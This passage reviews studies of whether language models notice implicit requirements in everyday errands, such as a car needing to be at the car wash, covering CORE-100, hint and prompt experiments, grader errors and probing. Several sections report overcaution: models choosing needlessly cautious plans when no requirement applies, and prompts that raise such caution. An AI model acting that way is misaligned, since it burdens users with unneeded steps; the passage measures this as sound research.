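Missing knowledge of the requirement does not easily explain the models' unnecessary caution, since they acted as if the requirement applied. They could be associating, for example, buying furniture with needing a vehicle. Some of these answers may also reflect a reasonable preference for the safer option. Driving home with a lamp is unnecessary but harmless, and about one in ten ratings also favoured the cautious choice when there was no requirement.

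Models most often missed the requirement when an object had to be present. They made the cautious choice in only 73% of answers to these scenarios, compared with 92–100% when the requirement concerned capability, validity, scope or procedure. GPT-5.4 got every question in those four groups right and missed requirements only in the 16 presence scenarios.

Presence requirements may be harder because nothing in the prompt looks like an obstacle. A couch's weight or a shop being closed is an obvious problem, but a person can easily walk 50 metres to a car wash. The model has to consider what the user will do on arrival to notice that the car must be there too.

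GPT-5.4 also usually gave the same answer to a prompt all seven times, so its answers consistently accounted for the missing object in some presence scenarios and overlooked it in others. If the model had learned the general rule that a service has to be able to reach the object it works on, this pattern would suggest that the wording determined whether it applied the rule. But it could have learned the requirement for only some services, and CORE-100 didn't test the requirements separately.

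Training a model to reason before answering does not guarantee high selectivity. DeepSeek R1 came second in the test, but GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before it answers, came eighth.

### Hints and stated requirements

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* reported that a minor hint raised accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points. The researchers took this as evidence that models fail to infer the requirement rather than lack the knowledge. One HOB hint changed "get my car washed" to "get my car washed at the car wash", which does not state the requirement, so a gain from it is some evidence that the model had the knowledge. But drawing attention to the car could also make a model recommend driving for errands that don't need a car, and the hinted prompts included no such errands.

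HOB's most explicit prompt reveals too much to help decide whether models lack world knowledge or rely on surface plausibility. It includes the fact that the car is at home and replaces the user's original question with how to get the car to the car wash.

For the final version, the researchers added either a clause stating the requirement or a neutral clause of similar length to the same place in the CORE-100 prompts. The neutral clause changed accuracy by only −2.3 to +0.1 points. Compared with the neutral clause, stating the requirement raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by no more than 7 for any other model.

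The gains therefore came from the content of the clause, and went mainly to the models that had been missing requirements. They are not evidence that the models relied on surface plausibility rather than lacked knowledge, because the clause supplied the fact that a model might have lacked.

### Prompts that appear to fix the problem

If a model has the knowledge, an instruction to think about the task might be enough to bring it into use. The CORE-100 researchers tested three such instructions on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B:

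- Think step by step.
- List the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed.
- Break the goal into the steps or resources it requires.

Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically significant change after correction for multiple comparisons. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 4 points. Half of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

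Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when a requirement applied, but it made unnecessary caution 5 points more common. A test made only of questions with requirements would not have shown this harm.

The same instruction appeared to work better on HOB, where the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly on all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. However, that share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the basic prompts with a requirement, while it rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on the rewritten prompts without one. The model had therefore become worse at noticing requirements, even though its overall score improved. GPT-5.4 improved on both groups in HOB, but CORE-100 did not confirm this. The tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

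A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most important resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's unnecessary caution by 31 points and cut its selectivity from 84 to 53. The model seems to have carried the imagined obstacle into its answer about the real situation, much as some models followed a counterfactual premise where it was irrelevant.

These results suggest that poor use of knowledge is harder to fix with a prompt than it first seemed. They don't show that the knowledge was missing, because three of the four models already met nearly all the requirements outside the presence group, so an instruction could improve little there.

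### A grader that enforces the requirement

Language models often grade other models' answers, and the grader can make errors too. GPT-5.4 graded 480 CORE-100 answers in two ways. When it saw only the question, the right answer and the response, its verdict always matched the option the answering model had chosen.

In the other condition, the grading instructions also described the requirement from the version of the prompt where it applied. GPT-5.4 then marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the no-requirement versions as wrong. A study using this grader would report extreme over-caution even in a model that had none. CORE-100 avoids this problem by having models choose between two labelled options and reading the choice automatically.

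Grading may help explain the large drops in accuracy reported in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a paper by three of the same researchers. The paper uses data from May 2026, before CORE-100 was validated. With the three instructions listed above, accuracy on prompts without a requirement fell by 35 to 64 points for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. In the July tests of the same models, the instructions changed unnecessary caution by no more than 5 points in either direction.

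A language model graded the May answers, and it might have penalised responses that mentioned a requirement before correctly setting it aside. Models told to list conditions would give such responses more often. This is only a possible explanation, because the two tests also used different prompts. Either way, the July results are more reliable, because people had validated the pairs and the scoring did not depend on a grader's judgement.

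### Looking for the requirement inside two models

Li and colleagues also looked for the requirement in the hidden states of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe distinguished prompts with the requirement from prompts without it with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B (chance was 50%). They conclude that the models represent the requirement but do not reliably use it when deciding.

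The probe is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. If the May pairs differed in wording as much as HOB's did, a probe could separate them by features such as length or the type of errand.

The study also used activation patching to copy the final token's hidden state from a run where the prompt stated the requirement into a run on the original prompt. This raised the right answer's log-probability advantage from 1.4 to 7.8 in Qwen3-14B but had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B (−0.07).

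In Qwen3-14B, the same patch lowered the right answer's advantage by only 0.84 on prompts without the requirement, so it seems to have done more than insert the word "drive". But the copied state came from a prompt that stated the requirement, so it could have added a fact that the model had not supplied itself. The result shows that Qwen3-14B can use the information once it is present. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch failed, either because the information does not influence the decision or because it does so at a different layer.

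### Plans that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tests a related failure with 1,145 requests that have an impossible premise hidden among numbers. In one, the user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand with an open funnel, carrying up to 8 kilograms at a time, and asks how many trips it will take. A model should point out that the sand would drain out of the funnel, but it can instead divide 300 by 8 and plan 38 trips.

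Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, recognised the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 8.8%. These rates make such failures look more common than they are, because the researchers kept requests that models got wrong and rewrote those that models handled too easily. They used four of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7, for this selection.

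Models tended to fail more often on requests with more numbers, as they would if they relied on a surface cue. But this compares different requests, and those with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

To find out whether models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers asked four of them about the impossible premise on its own. The models recognised it as impossible in 90–97% of cases, which is good evidence that the knowledge was available when they made their plans. Most of the other studies lack a separate knowledge check of this kind.

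However, the researchers asked again only about cases in which the model had noticed the problem but made the plan anyway, so its first response had already shown the knowledge. Across the 12 models, 29–60% of responses never mentioned the problem, and asking again about those would have tested for missing knowledge much better. The follow-up also used only impossible premises, so a model inclined to call things impossible would do well on it.

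In this test, telling a model to check first whether the tools and conditions could accomplish the task raised the success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the test has no matched requests that would work, such as moving the sand in a bucket, so it can't show whether the instruction also makes models reject workable plans. The CORE-100 results give a reason to check this.

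### One question under different prompts

Jo examined the car-wash question itself by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 six different system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's question. The distance was 100 metres, and each prompt had 20 trials:

| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
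| Role and a reasoning framework | 85% |
| Role, framework and facts | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

The framework required the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. With the framework alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct responses, but in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

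The framework contained no facts about cars, so Claude must have known or inferred that the car had to be at the car wash. This is fairly strong evidence against missing knowledge as the cause of the failure, for this one question and model. The lower score with facts about the user is weaker evidence, because those facts included where the car was parked but not that a car wash needs the car. Jo also didn't ask a matched question for which walking was right, so the framework may have made Claude more likely to recommend driving in general.

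When Claude answered wrongly without a system prompt, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Claude then corrected itself in 95% of cases. But Jo acknowledges that the follow-up question practically reveals the answer.

In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same framework. When the framework was part of a much longer system prompt for an interview-coaching product, Claude recommended driving, the correct answer, in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which Jo believes made Claude answer before it had reasoned.

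One response from a separate trial of the product fits this explanation. It first recommended walking, then noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The model had the relevant knowledge and applied it only after giving its opening answer. But only 7 of the 40 responses to the longer prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so a premature answer followed by correct reasoning was not the usual pattern. Jo also never tested Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it is unclear how much the framework contributed to its perfect score.

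### A famous question and newer models

The car-wash question has become less useful as a test because it is well known. A discussion on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments, and later training data may include the question and its answer. A model could then recommend driving because it has memorized the answer.

Paired questions reduce this problem, because a model that had learned to say "drive" whenever somebody asked about walking or driving would be wrong when the requirement was absent. But a model could still memorise the answer for car washes alone, which would raise its selectivity without making it better at other errands. In CORE-100, models recommended driving in only 46% of answers on average when the user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street. If they had memorised the car wash answer, it did not reliably carry over to this similar errand.

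CORE-100 covers only models available by July 2026, and developers have released more capable ones since. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met every presence requirement, so newer models may seldom recommend leaving a needed car at home. Unnecessary caution may last longer, since both models made the cautious choice in 17–18% of answers when nothing required it.
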